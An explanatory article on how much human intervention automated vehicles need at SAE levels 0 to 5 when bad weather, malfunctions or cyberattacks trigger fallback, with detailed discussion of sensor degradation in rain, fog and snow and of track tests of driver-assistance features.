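# How Much Human Intervention Automated Vehicles Still Need in Bad Weather, After Malfunctions and Under Cyberattack

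## What does each level of automation expect of a human?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving for sustained stretches. The term covers both a car that keeps its lane on the motorway while the driver watches and a taxi that collects passengers with nobody in the front seat. What people must do differs greatly between the two, and the difference is clearest when snow hides the lane markings, a sensor or brake fails, or someone attacks the vehicle's computers.

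Engineers and regulators describe this division of work with six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued them in January 2014 as J3016. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text. The US Department of Transportation and the United Nations have adopted the levels, according to *Levels of Automation*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American industry association.

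As of September 2026, standards catalogues list no successor to SAE International's April 2021 edition, and dealers still sell it as the latest. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) remains in its first edition, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) lists it as current but under review. Work on a committee draft of its replacement began in August 2023, according to the German standards institute's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, so some of the definitions below may change.

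### The terms

The scheme is based on the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving. This includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. SAE International excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, which it calls strategic functions. Deciding to send a car out despite a bad forecast is therefore outside the driving task at every level. SAE also gives the decision to switch on the automation to a driver or dispatcher, even when the vehicle needs no driver.

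A Level 1 or Level 2 feature does part of the driving task, while a human driver does the rest and supervises the feature. People commonly call these features "driver assistance", but SAE's collective term is "driver support", and its tables use "driver assistance" only for Level 1. From Level 3 up, the machine performs the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS).

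Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Designers may limit the domain by road type, speed, geography, time of day or weather. One of SAE's examples is a lorry that runs only by day, on a fixed route between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. Another is a motorway feature for slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. A manufacturer can include snow in the domain if its system copes with it.

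Fallback is the response to either a failure that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving or an exit from the operational design domain. A person who performs the fallback may continue driving manually or stop the vehicle. An ADS that performs it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Engineers call the driving that gets it there a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by parking on the hard shoulder, returning automatically to the depot or even stopping in its lane of travel.

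Level 3 is the only level at which the system hands the fallback to a person. It does so through a request to intervene, which is an alert to take over promptly. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user. They must be qualified and able to drive, and they need not watch the road but must respond to the alert or to a failure evident from the seat. SAE compares them to a person who notices a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having listened for it. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, repeats the definition unchanged.

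With these terms the six levels fit into one table, adapted from the summary in the standard.

| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who performs the fallback? | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system (the system either steers or controls speed) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
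| 2: partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who becomes the driver | Limited |
| 4: high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Level 0 cars can have a lot of electronics. SAE does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and leaves the rest of the driving to the human. It also excludes conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed without reacting to the car in front.

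A Level 3 system already monitors the road. A Level 4 system also handles the fallback, so the human doesn't have to be ready to take over and can sleep. Summaries for the general public often get this difference wrong. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference page from the Russian newspaper, distinguishes the two levels by whether the driver must pay constant attention.

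### A level describes a job, and the job belongs to a feature

SAE International defines each level by the roles that the design assigns to the human and the machine, regardless of how well either performs them. It gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. That person still has the role of driver, despite performing it badly.

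A test drive cannot establish a car's level of automation, because the level depends on what the manufacturer designs the feature to do and what it leaves to the user. SAE International publishes a flow chart for assigning levels but warns that its questions cannot be answered by observing the car. A Level 2 feature could drive thousands of miles without a correction and still be Level 2, because its designers rely on a driver to catch the next mistake. Frequent mistakes would make a Level 4 system a poor one but would not lower its level. A level is therefore weak evidence of safety, and manufacturers can choose a low one for a capable product. SAE also describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so they do not settle a driver's duties under traffic law.

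The level also applies to whichever feature is engaged at the time, and one car may have several features. SAE describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 1 lane centring and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams. Its owner is a driver on the way to the motorway, a fallback-ready user in the jam, and a driver again when the traffic clears. If the car had a Level 4 motorway feature, the same person would be a passenger while it was on. "A Level 3 car" is therefore shorthand, and after a crash in a storm, that label alone is not enough to establish who was supposed to be watching the road.

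### Three triggers, and a missing fourth

Bad weather usually triggers the fallback by taking the vehicle out of its operational design domain. The limits of that domain can be flexible. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature needs clearly visible lane lines. When they are obscured for a short stretch, it keeps driving by using a digital map, its other sensors or the path of the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it issues a request to intervene. SAE leaves it to the ADS to determine when a change in conditions calls for the fallback, so a system that misjudges the snow may never issue that request.

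A fault inside the automated system can also trigger a handover. For example, if a radar sensor on a Level 3 car no longer detects objects reliably, the system alerts the user, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds to allow an orderly handover. A Level 4 vehicle has nobody to alert, so if one of its computing modules fails, it switches to a redundant module and uses that to reach a minimal risk condition.

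The vehicle itself can fail, as well as its automation. SAE classes both a burst tyre and a failed radar as a "system failure", but at Level 3 the user learns of them in different ways. The ADS has to detect its own faults and issue the request to intervene. When a tyre bursts, the user feels the car pull hard to one side and has to respond even if no alert comes. However, SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not make the system drive any worse.

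When a sticking brake caliper pulls a car to the left, a driver using a Level 2 feature has to notice the drift and either correct it or switch the feature off. At Level 4, the ADS recognises and corrects the drift from the same kind of fault, and continues driving at reduced capability until it reaches a minimal risk condition.

Some events disable the ADS so completely that it cannot perform a fallback. For these cases, SAE describes a failure mitigation strategy, a function of the vehicle rather than the ADS, which brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. This function can also stop the vehicle when a Level 3 user keeps ignoring a request to intervene.

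SAE J3016 has no separate category for cyberattack. Its definition of fallback covers only system failure and exit from the operational design domain, so an attack counts only if it causes one of these. If an intruder disables a computing module, that is a system failure and the usual response follows. But if an intruder feeds the vehicle plausible false data while every component appears to be working normally, the system may not detect any condition that calls for fallback. The Level 3 user would then receive no alert, and nothing would prompt the Level 4 vehicle to stop. This is an inference from the definitions, and a well-defended system may detect the intrusion by other means.

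### One snowstorm at four levels

A motorway journey might begin in light snow. Over half an hour the snow thickens, covers the lane markings, and becomes a white-out in which nobody can see past the bonnet.

A driver using a Level 2 feature in snow has to watch the road the whole time. The feature may lose track of the lane markings and stop steering, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes the driver as ready to take control "with or without warning". The driver also has to judge whether the weather is suitable for using the feature. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to recognise when it is about to exceed its limits and to permit engagement only within them, but lists no such function for Level 2. A prudent Level 2 driver therefore switches the feature off well before the snow is heavy enough to make it fail.

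At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may not have been watching the road for some time. The system handles the first patches of covered lane markings, then detects that it is leaving its operating domain and requests that the user take over. It can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, but how long people need has to be determined by experiment. The user then drives manually or, if that seems unwise, stops somewhere safe. The system makes the request because conditions have become too hard for it, so the user has to start driving on the worst part of the trip.

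A Level 4 vehicle built for fair weather handles the same situation without human help. In the Alliance's version of the example, it moves to a safe location when it meets a snowstorm outside its domain. The Alliance adds that at Level 4 the driver "is not allowed to intervene". This is stricter than the SAE standard, which lets designers permit or forbid a takeover. A vehicle with a steering wheel may offer the person behind it the option to drive on. This offer differs from a request to intervene because the passenger can ignore it and the vehicle will still reach a minimal risk condition. However, the passenger may not reach the destination. Unless somebody drives the vehicle out manually, it stays there until the snow eases or a crew retrieves it, which is known as field recovery.

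Level 5 removes the designer's limits on weather. The vehicle can continue through snow that would stop a Level 4 vehicle, because SAE defines Level 5's range as all on-road conditions that a human driver could manage. A Level 5 system may also have to stop in conditions where no human could drive, and the SAE standard gives a white-out snowstorm as an example. Even full automation therefore does not guarantee that the vehicle will finish the trip, and in a worsening storm Levels 4 and 5 differ in when they stop. Kommersant reports that no system had reached Level 5 as of early 2026, so the comparison is hypothetical for now.

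### Advice from a distance, and driving from a distance

People can also help a driverless vehicle remotely. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists terms for this remote support among the main changes in the current edition of the levels, along with clearer wording on the border between Levels 3 and 4. The two changes are related because the kind of remote help a vehicle depends on can determine whether it is Level 3 or Level 4.

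In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS still performs the whole driving task. In one example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another example, the vehicle cannot find a way around unannounced roadworks, so the assistant supplies a new path, which the vehicle then drives by itself.

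In remote driving, by contrast, a person performs some or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time and can overrule the system's steering and braking. The remote driver need not be far away. SAE's definition includes someone who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob while standing beside it or even sitting in the back seat.

A Level 4 vehicle that needs advice is still Level 4, because the system handles both the driving and the fallback. If nobody answers the call from the vehicle at the roadworks, it stays where it is and its passengers are late. Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, assigns the work in the same way (AVSC, 2023). When circumstances exceed the design, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and the remote human offers advice without directly controlling the vehicle.

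A vehicle whose driver's seat is empty or absent is Level 3 if it relies on a remote person to take over when its system fails or leaves its domain. SAE calls that person a remote fallback-ready user. Before 2021, SAE limited the category of vehicles built for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5, but the current edition of its standard also includes this type of Level 3 vehicle.

However, a vehicle can still be Level 4 rather than Level 3 if a person sometimes drives it remotely. In another of SAE's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a closed campus breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard. The vehicle had already completed the fallback itself when the remote driver took over. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* likewise covers Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes and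 allows remote driving under very limited conditions. The level depends on whether the design needs a person for the driving or the fallback, not on whether a person ever drives the vehicle.

The line between remote assistance and driving is less clear in practice than in the definitions. SAE counts manoeuvre planning as part of the driving task, and a remote assistant who draws a path round roadworks appears to be doing a little of it. SAE maintains that the ADS still performs the complete task along that path. This is convincing when the vehicle is stopped and waiting, but much less so when it is moving and needs an answer at once. BSI's (2023) vocabulary for automated vehicles partly addresses this by excluding "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to a United Nations working group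 that had failed to agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". The proposal would treat both as support for tactical functions while the ADS performs the entire driving task.

By August 2026, AVSC (2026) had described remote assistance as an important operational function for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles and issued a common baseline for training and assessing remote assistants. SAE groups these assistants under fleet operations, along with dispatchers, mechanics and the staff who deal with breakdowns and the police. A vehicle's level of automation does not depend on any of these people. A Level 4 fleet would still be Level 4 if its operator employed one remote assistant for every vehicle and each was busy all day.

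## How do rain, fog, snow and floods impair automated driving?

In bad weather, an automated vehicle's sensors deliver less information about what lies ahead, and its tyres have less grip. These problems make each other worse, because a car that takes longer to stop needs to detect obstacles from farther away.

Automated vehicles carry cameras, usually radar, and often lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The three work at different wavelengths, so fog and rain affect them differently.

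### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter an object's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it. The object gets dimmer and a grey veil forms over it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated this with a standard formula, Koschmieder's law, which gives the brightness of each pixel as

I = J·t + A(1 − t).

J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. The factor t = exp(−βd) is the share of the object's light that gets through a distance d of fog with density β. As d grows, t approaches zero and the pixel shows only fog. Software can increase the remaining contrast, but it cannot recover a pedestrian who has become indistinguishable from the fog.

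Glare also removes contrast. A low sun or headlights reflected off a wet road can overexpose part of the image, and sunlit fog scatters extra light towards the lens along the whole line of sight.

Rain on the glass in front of a camera affects it more than rain in the air. The best evidence comes from an outdoor test site that the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran from January 2022 to March 2024, with fixed targets up to 250 m from the sensors. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) describe a day with two spells of rain. The first exceeded 100 mm an hour, about as heavy as British rain gets, and image sharpness fell as the rain intensified. The second stayed below 7 mm an hour, and the camera performed well for half an hour. Then drops formed on the window of its housing, and sharpness at times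 fell below its level in the first spell.

### Lidar

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if the fog removes light at a rate a per metre, the share that survives the round trip to a target at distance R is exp(−2aR). The rate depends on the visibility V, which one common convention defines as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky falls to 2%. This gives exp(−aV) = 0.02, so a is about 3.912/V.

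At a visibility of 100 m, the extinction coefficient a is about 0.039 per metre, so about 14% of the signal survives the round trip to a target at 25 m and 2% survives the round trip to one at 50 m. These losses add to the weakening with distance that occurs even in clear air, where a surface that fills the beam returns a quarter as much light from 50 m as from 25 m.

The World Meteorological Organization sets the threshold at 5% rather than 2%. Panwar and colleagues also use 5%, which gives *a* ≈ 3.0/*V* and raises the two shares to 22% and 5%. A visibility limit in a vehicle's specification is therefore hard to interpret unless the manufacturer also states the threshold.

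Both versions assume that fog weakens near-infrared light about as much as visible light. Visibility refers to light at 0.55 micrometres, while most automotive lidars work at about 0.9 or 1.55. *Adaptive inversion algorithm for 1.5 um visibility lidar* (2017) describes the Kruse formula, the usual correction between wavelengths. The assumption is reasonable in thick fog, where most droplets are larger than either wavelength, but weaker in haze, whose particles are finer. *Application of Laser Systems for Detection and Ranging* reports that lasers at 0.905 micrometres kept their performance much better in humidity, rain and fog than lasers at 1.55.

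Estimates of how much range a lidar loses in fog and snow vary widely. *Perception Simplex* (2022) assumes that range shrinks in proportion to the rise in attenuation, which would cut it by a factor of 100 in dense fog. This is too pessimistic, because in clear air the spreading of the light limits range long before attenuation does. By contrast, *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites measurements by Kutila and colleagues, who found a loss of only 25% but had no accurate record of how dense the fog or snow was. In the simulation by Panwar and colleagues, a lidar in fog with 50 m visibility received almost nothing from beyond 36 m.

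Fog also produces false returns: when light scattered back by nearby droplets is stronger than the echo from the real target, the lidar reports a point in mid-air. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, left three commercial lidars on a German airfield for six months and counted these points. One model began to report them when visibility fell below 2,500 m and another only below 800 m, while the third reported almost none in fog. Nearly all of the second model's false points were within half a metre of the sensor, where software can easily discard them, but the first model's were up to 10 m away, where a real obstacle might be. A weather limit that suits one lidar may therefore be wrong for a different model.

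Rain generally harms lidar less than fog does, because the same amount of water blocks far less light in a few large drops than in many tiny ones. The review *The Perception System of Intelligent Ground Vehicles in All Weather Conditions* likewise rates fog as worse for lidar than rain or snow. But *Empirical Analysis* cites a simulation by Goodin and colleagues in which heavy rain, at 45 mm an hour, still shortened recognition distance by about 30% and removed 45% of the lidar points.

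### Radar

Automotive radar usually works at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog droplets are at least a hundred times smaller than the wavelength, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Raindrops are much closer to it in size and affect the waves more. At the British test site, each extra millimetre of rain an hour weakened the radar signal from a target 175 m away by about 0.16 decibels, so rain of 20 mm an hour roughly halved the returned power. In the heaviest burst, which included some hail, the signal fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength.

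Although radar penetrates bad weather, it captures less detail than lidar. Smith and colleagues' lidar returned more than 1,000 points from a target 37 m away, whereas their radar represented each target by one or a few points. Radar measures distance and speed well, but having so few points makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a roadside barrier, or to see a child standing beside a van.

Fog may also weaken radar by wetting surfaces. During one foggy morning at the test site, visibility stayed about equally poor from 3 am while the radar signal kept falling. Smith and colleagues attribute the decline to water collecting on the targets and the sensor. After the fog cleared, the signals from two of the three targets returned to normal, but the third stayed weak. Panwar and colleagues deliberately left radar undegraded in their simulated fog. This is reasonable for the effect of fog in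 the air, but it makes radar look more dependable than it would be on a wet car.

### Covered sensors and covered roads

Every sensor sits behind a window or cover that spray, slush, frost or mud can block even after the weather has improved. Manufacturers can fit heaters, wipers, washers and water-repellent coatings, but cleaning eventually wears the surface. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) summarises track tests of five vehicles, in which rain and ice disrupted the systems that combined radar with cameras, but less consistently than the one that relied on cameras alone.

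Snow covers the things that sensors need to detect, so better sensors cannot fully solve the problem. A feature that steers by lane markings cannot follow them when they are buried. Many Level 4 vehicles rely instead on map matching, comparing the kerbs, poles, walls and road surface around them with a detailed stored map to work out their position to within a few centimetres. Snowbanks change the shape of kerbs and verges, and snow on the road hides the patterns of its surface. Tall objects such as buildings still match the map, so the vehicle can still estimate its position, but with less certainty. Satellite positioning can help, but an ordinary receiver may be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane.

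Even perfect positioning isn't enough to determine where a vehicle should drive in deep snow. Drivers follow the ruts left by vehicles ahead, and those ruts may straddle two painted lanes, so an automated vehicle that keeps exactly to the mapped lane could be the only one doing so.

### Grip and standing water

Snow lengthens a car's braking distance, however good its sensors are. With its brakes fully applied, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, that is about 14 m when μ is 0.7, typical of good asphalt, and about 49 m when μ is 0.2, typical of packed snow. A half-second delay before the brakes act would add about 7 m to each distance.

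In freezing fog with 100 m visibility, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2 has to detect an obstacle from more than 50 m away. At that distance, its lidar receives less than 2% of the signal it would receive in clear air. This leaves little margin, and the most effective remedy is to slow down. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, halving the speed to 25 km/h reduces the braking distance from 49 m to about 12 m.

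The vehicle also has to estimate road friction before it brakes or steers. Black ice and wet asphalt can look alike in camera images, and friction can change within a few metres, for instance at the start of a bridge.

Standing water is harder still, because a puddle 3 cm deep can look the same as a flooded dip deep enough to float the car. At the shallow angle from which a car approaches, the water acts much like a mirror. The camera records a reflection of the sky or buildings, and most of the lidar pulse bounces away from the vehicle, leaving a gap in the data or a false image of objects below the road. Radar does not measure the water's depth either.

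If a vehicle's map stores the height of the road and the vehicle can locate the water's edge, it can estimate the depth from the difference in height, provided that the flood has not washed the road away. It can also judge depth by how far the water rises up a kerb or the wheels of another car, though people use the same clues and often get them wrong. The vehicle needs to slow down for a film of water a few millimetres deep, which can make tyres aquaplane at motorway speed, but it should not enter deep water at any speed. Robotaxi operators have had to deal with deep water, as the section on driverless services describes.

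### How much detection suffers, and what sensor fusion recovers

Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor so that one can make up for another's weakness. Researchers usually score the result by average precision, out of 100. The score rises when a detector finds objects that are present and falls when it reports objects that are not.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested fusion in real weather using K-Radar, a dataset of 58 driving sequences recorded with cameras, lidar and radar. They added a camera to an existing detector that fuses lidar and radar, and did so in two ways. Ordinary fusion uses the whole image. Their own method, Reliability-Aware Fusion (RAF), estimates how reliable each part of the image is and suppresses the parts that snow or water has spoiled. The table gives the scores for locating saloon cars, as seen from above.

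| Weather | Lidar and radar | With camera, ordinary fusion | With camera, RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.8 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Overcast | 88.6 | 83.5 | 88.2 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 59.3 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Light snow | 80.9 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
| All | 77.5 | 78.6 | 82.0 |

Differences between rows reflect more than the weather. Scores are higher in fog than in normal conditions, presumably because the foggy sequences contained easier traffic. Comparisons within a row are more reliable because all methods were tested on the same scenes. In heavy snow, RAF scored 6.6 points higher than lidar and radar alone, but still more than 20 points below its score in normal weather.

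An extra sensor can also make detection worse if the system can't tell which sensors to trust. Park and colleagues separately analysed the sequences in which snow, rain or fog covered the entire camera image. On these, lidar and radar together scored 59.0 without the camera, and adding it by ordinary fusion lowered the score to 55.6. RAF restored the score to 59.0, which means it had learned to ignore the camera. With a second detector, adding the camera and retraining everything reduced the score from 38.8 to 25.4.

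In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) simulated the damage to control it more tightly. They used nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore, and either blurred patches of the camera images or deleted lidar points at random. They then ran a widely used fusion model on the altered data without retraining it. With the camera alone, blurring reduced the model's score from 35.6 to 20.9. With both sensors, it reduced the score only from 68.5 to 65.7, because the model relied mostly on lidar. Deleting 90% of the lidar points reduced the combined score to 50.1, compared with 34.1 for the damaged lidar alone, so adding a clean camera recovered about half of what the lidar had lost.

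Deleting points at random is a milder test than real fog, which removes distant points first and adds false ones nearby. Even so, in one example from the study, with 90% of its lidar points missing and no camera, the model failed to detect an object until five samples later, when the object was closer. The dataset has two samples a second, so the delay was about 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 m.

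Training a detector on foggy images can recover more of the performance lost to fog than adding radar does, at least in simulation. Panwar and colleagues generated 666 scenes in a driving simulator, each in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. A camera-based detector trained on clear images scored 69.2 in clear air, but 56.1, 45.9 and 27.2 at the three fog levels. The same detector trained on foggy images scored 69.3, 71.6 and 64.7 in fog. Defogging the images with software before detection recovered only a third to a half of the loss. In a separate test with lidar and camera, adding radar raised the score by about one point at each fog level. The radar covered only the front of the vehicle, so the test may understate its value.

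The near-complete recovery at 50 m visibility should be interpreted with some caution. Simulated fog is uniform and leaves the lenses dry, whereas the British measurements suggest that wet surfaces can impair sensing as much as conditions in the air. Panwar and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, also measured only how well vehicles were detected, and a pedestrian in dark clothing is smaller and harder to distinguish from the background.

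### How can a vehicle tell that it is reaching its limit?

From Level 3 up, the ADS itself has to recognise when the weather exceeds its limits. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks this task into steps, using the example of automated lorries that run between depots. The system must measure the conditions correctly, compare them with its operational design domain, and start a minimal risk manoeuvre if they fall outside it. The paper treats leaving the domain as inevitable on open roads, however well the operator plans.

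A vehicle can draw on several kinds of evidence about the weather:

- **Sensor self-checks.** The system can look for blurred patches in the camera image, lidar points in mid-air, or weak echoes from signs that its map says are there. It can also compare sensors with each other. RAF's estimate of image reliability could serve the same purpose.
- **Signals from the car.** Wiper speed and the windscreen's rain sensor indicate rain, and the thermometer warns of possible ice. The anti-lock brakes and traction control reveal low friction when a wheel starts to slip, but gentle driving on a straight road reveals very little.
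- **Outside information.** Forecasts, weather radar and reports from other vehicles can keep a vehicle from setting out or let it turn back early. They describe areas that may be kilometres across, and a fog bank can be much smaller.

These signals can be misleading. In rain and fog at the British test site, the lidar's echoes from the targets weakened while the number of points on each target rose, probably because wet surfaces scattered more light. A self-check based only on the number of points would have indicated that the lidar was working better than usual.

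Smith and colleagues doubt that a fixed weather limit, such as a maximum rainfall rate, can be enough, although engineers can test such a limit and regulators can understand it. Even with five rain instruments on a site 250 m long, their measurements of the rainfall rate in a given minute were uncertain by up to about 20 mm an hour. They also found no consistent match between the weather and the state of the sensors, which took time to dry after the rain stopped. They conclude that the vehicle has to assess its own sensor performance as well as the weather.

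Combinations of conditions add to the difficulty. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues that designers can easily state the range of some single quantities, but that the connections between quantities are almost impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather. For example, light rain may be safe by day but unsafe at night when facing a line of low headlights. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, notes that the limits engineers write for the whole system may not match the limits of the data from which its software learned. A car could be within its permitted rainfall and still meet a kind of spray that was missing from its detector's training data.

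Gradual degradation is harder to detect than a sudden failure. When a cable breaks, the data stop and a simple check detects the fault within a fraction of a second. As fog thickens, however, data keep arriving in the right format and each frame looks much like the one before. Distant objects disappear from the data first, and the result looks the same as an empty road. Smith and colleagues give the example of a camera whose range falls from 100 m to 20 m in heavy rain. Unless the system accounts for the loss, it may treat the absence of detections beyond 20 m as evidence that nothing is there.

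Comparing sensors helps less in bad weather than after an ordinary fault, because the weather can weaken all of them at once. Performance can also start to fall faster with little warning. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the lidar-only system's score fell by about 8 points when it lost the first 60% of lidar points, and by 23 more when it lost another 30%. A system that waits until detection is clearly poor may already be in the range where further data loss sharply reduces performance.

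Designers can make the vehicle respond in stages. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that restricts how the vehicle drives as it nears the edge of its domain, before normal driving becomes unsafe. The vehicle might slow down, leave more distance and avoid overtaking while it still has enough sensor range to stop. Designers have to judge where to set the thresholds. Overly sensitive thresholds give Level 3 users needless requests to intervene and make Level 4 vehicles stop in ordinary drizzle. If the thresholds are too lax, the user takes over, or the vehicle looks for a place to stop, when visibility and grip are already at their worst.

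## What must the driver do at Levels 1 and 2?

At Levels 1 and 2 the driver is the fallback throughout the journey, even when the feature is working well. Many cars display a message when a camera is dirty or a radar fails, but neither level guarantees a warning, so drivers can't rely on one.

A Level 1 driver still steers or controls the speed, and so keeps some feel for the road. A Level 2 driver may barely steer, accelerate or brake for many minutes, but has the same duty to watch.

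### How the assistance fails

A failure is easiest for the driver to handle when the feature switches off with a loud chime. It is harder to handle when only half of the assistance stops, or when the feature stays on and does the wrong thing. The table gives some typical cases, though the details differ between cars.

| What goes wrong | What the feature may do | What the driver may notice | What the driver has to do |
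|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun blinds the camera | Stop steering, while radar-based cruise control continues | An icon that changes colour, perhaps a chime | Steer, and usually slow down |
| Snow or worn paint hides the lane markings | Stop steering, or follow a rut or a seam in the road | A drift to one side | Correct the steering and switch the feature off |
| Slush covers the radar | Switch off cruise control | A message, or a car that starts to slow | Take over the speed |
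| A knock leaves the radar slightly out of line | Brake late, or brake for a car in the next lane | Nothing until the mistake happens | Brake or accelerate, then have the radar repaired |
| The software detects an obstacle that isn't there | Brake suddenly | The braking itself | Press the accelerator, if the road is clear |

Steering failures leave the driver very little time. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, on a motorway bend with a radius R of 700 m. If the steering assistance stops and the car runs straight on, it is about d²/(2R) away from its proper path after travelling a distance d. The car has 0.9 m to spare on each side and uses this up in about 35 m, which takes little more than a second at 110 km/h. After two seconds it is about 2.7 m off course, well into the next lane or over the edge of the road.

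Speed control can be dangerous even when it works as designed. Cruise control holds the speed the driver chose, and on a road that has turned icy it may keep holding it until a wheel slips. No component has failed, so there is no fault to trigger a warning.

Drivers often have to correct these features in heavy traffic, even in ordinary conditions. For *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, drove new cars in heavy traffic and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles on average, or about every nine minutes. Drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in, followed by poor lane centring. These were errors by working systems, so the figures do not measure how drivers cope with bad weather or broken parts.

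There is much less public evidence on malfunctions. In 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla cars that slowed down unexpectedly. It closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Drivers feel unwanted braking immediately, so the outcome is little guide to what happens when a radar or a steering motor fails without obvious signs.

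### Track tests in rain and fog

In the best-known rain tests, from 2021, AAA's engineers sprayed each test car's windscreen through a nozzle fed by a water tank and high-pressure pump in the cargo area (Automotive Testing Technology International). They drove towards a stopped vehicle on a closed course and relied on automatic emergency braking. AAA's *Rained Out* (2021) reports collision rates of 17% at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h). In separate runs with lane-keeping assistance, the cars left their lane 69% of the time.

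The spray wetted the glass but left the air, the road and the obstacle dry, so it was a good test of one problem, water in front of the camera. The British measurements in the previous section suggest that this can matter more than rain in the air. Real rain would also lengthen the braking distance and weaken the radar signal. The cars tested are now at least five years old, and manufacturers have since changed both cameras and software.

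4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* describes how ADAC, the German motoring club, ran a more recent test in a hall where engineers can produce heavy rain, dense fog and different lighting. Several new cars drove at a steady 30 km/h towards a stationary vehicle or a dummy pedestrian crossing the road, and ADAC repeated each run several times. In dense fog, many of the cars failed to detect the target reliably, and some hit it. The Mercedes CLA performed well even in fog and darkness.

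A car at 30 km/h can stop in less than 10 m on wet asphalt once the brakes are fully on. Failures at that speed therefore suggest the system recognised the target very late or not at all. 4activeSystems supplied the dummies and gives no failure rates, so its account supports the general finding better than it supports any comparison with AAA's percentages.

Both tests examined emergency braking rather than Level 2 features, but the two often share cameras and radar, so a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in one mode may well fail in the other. Neither test measured what drivers did when the system failed, and 30 km/h is far below the motorway speeds at which people use Level 2 features most.

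Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has started to vary its test conditions. The reason, according to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, is that a system tuned to a narrow set of tests can score well and still perform worse after small, realistic changes. The variations in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* include rain, fog, dirt, ice, near-darkness and glare from the sun or headlights. These checks also concern crash avoidance, and should eventually give buyers better information about which cars cope with bad weather.

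### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

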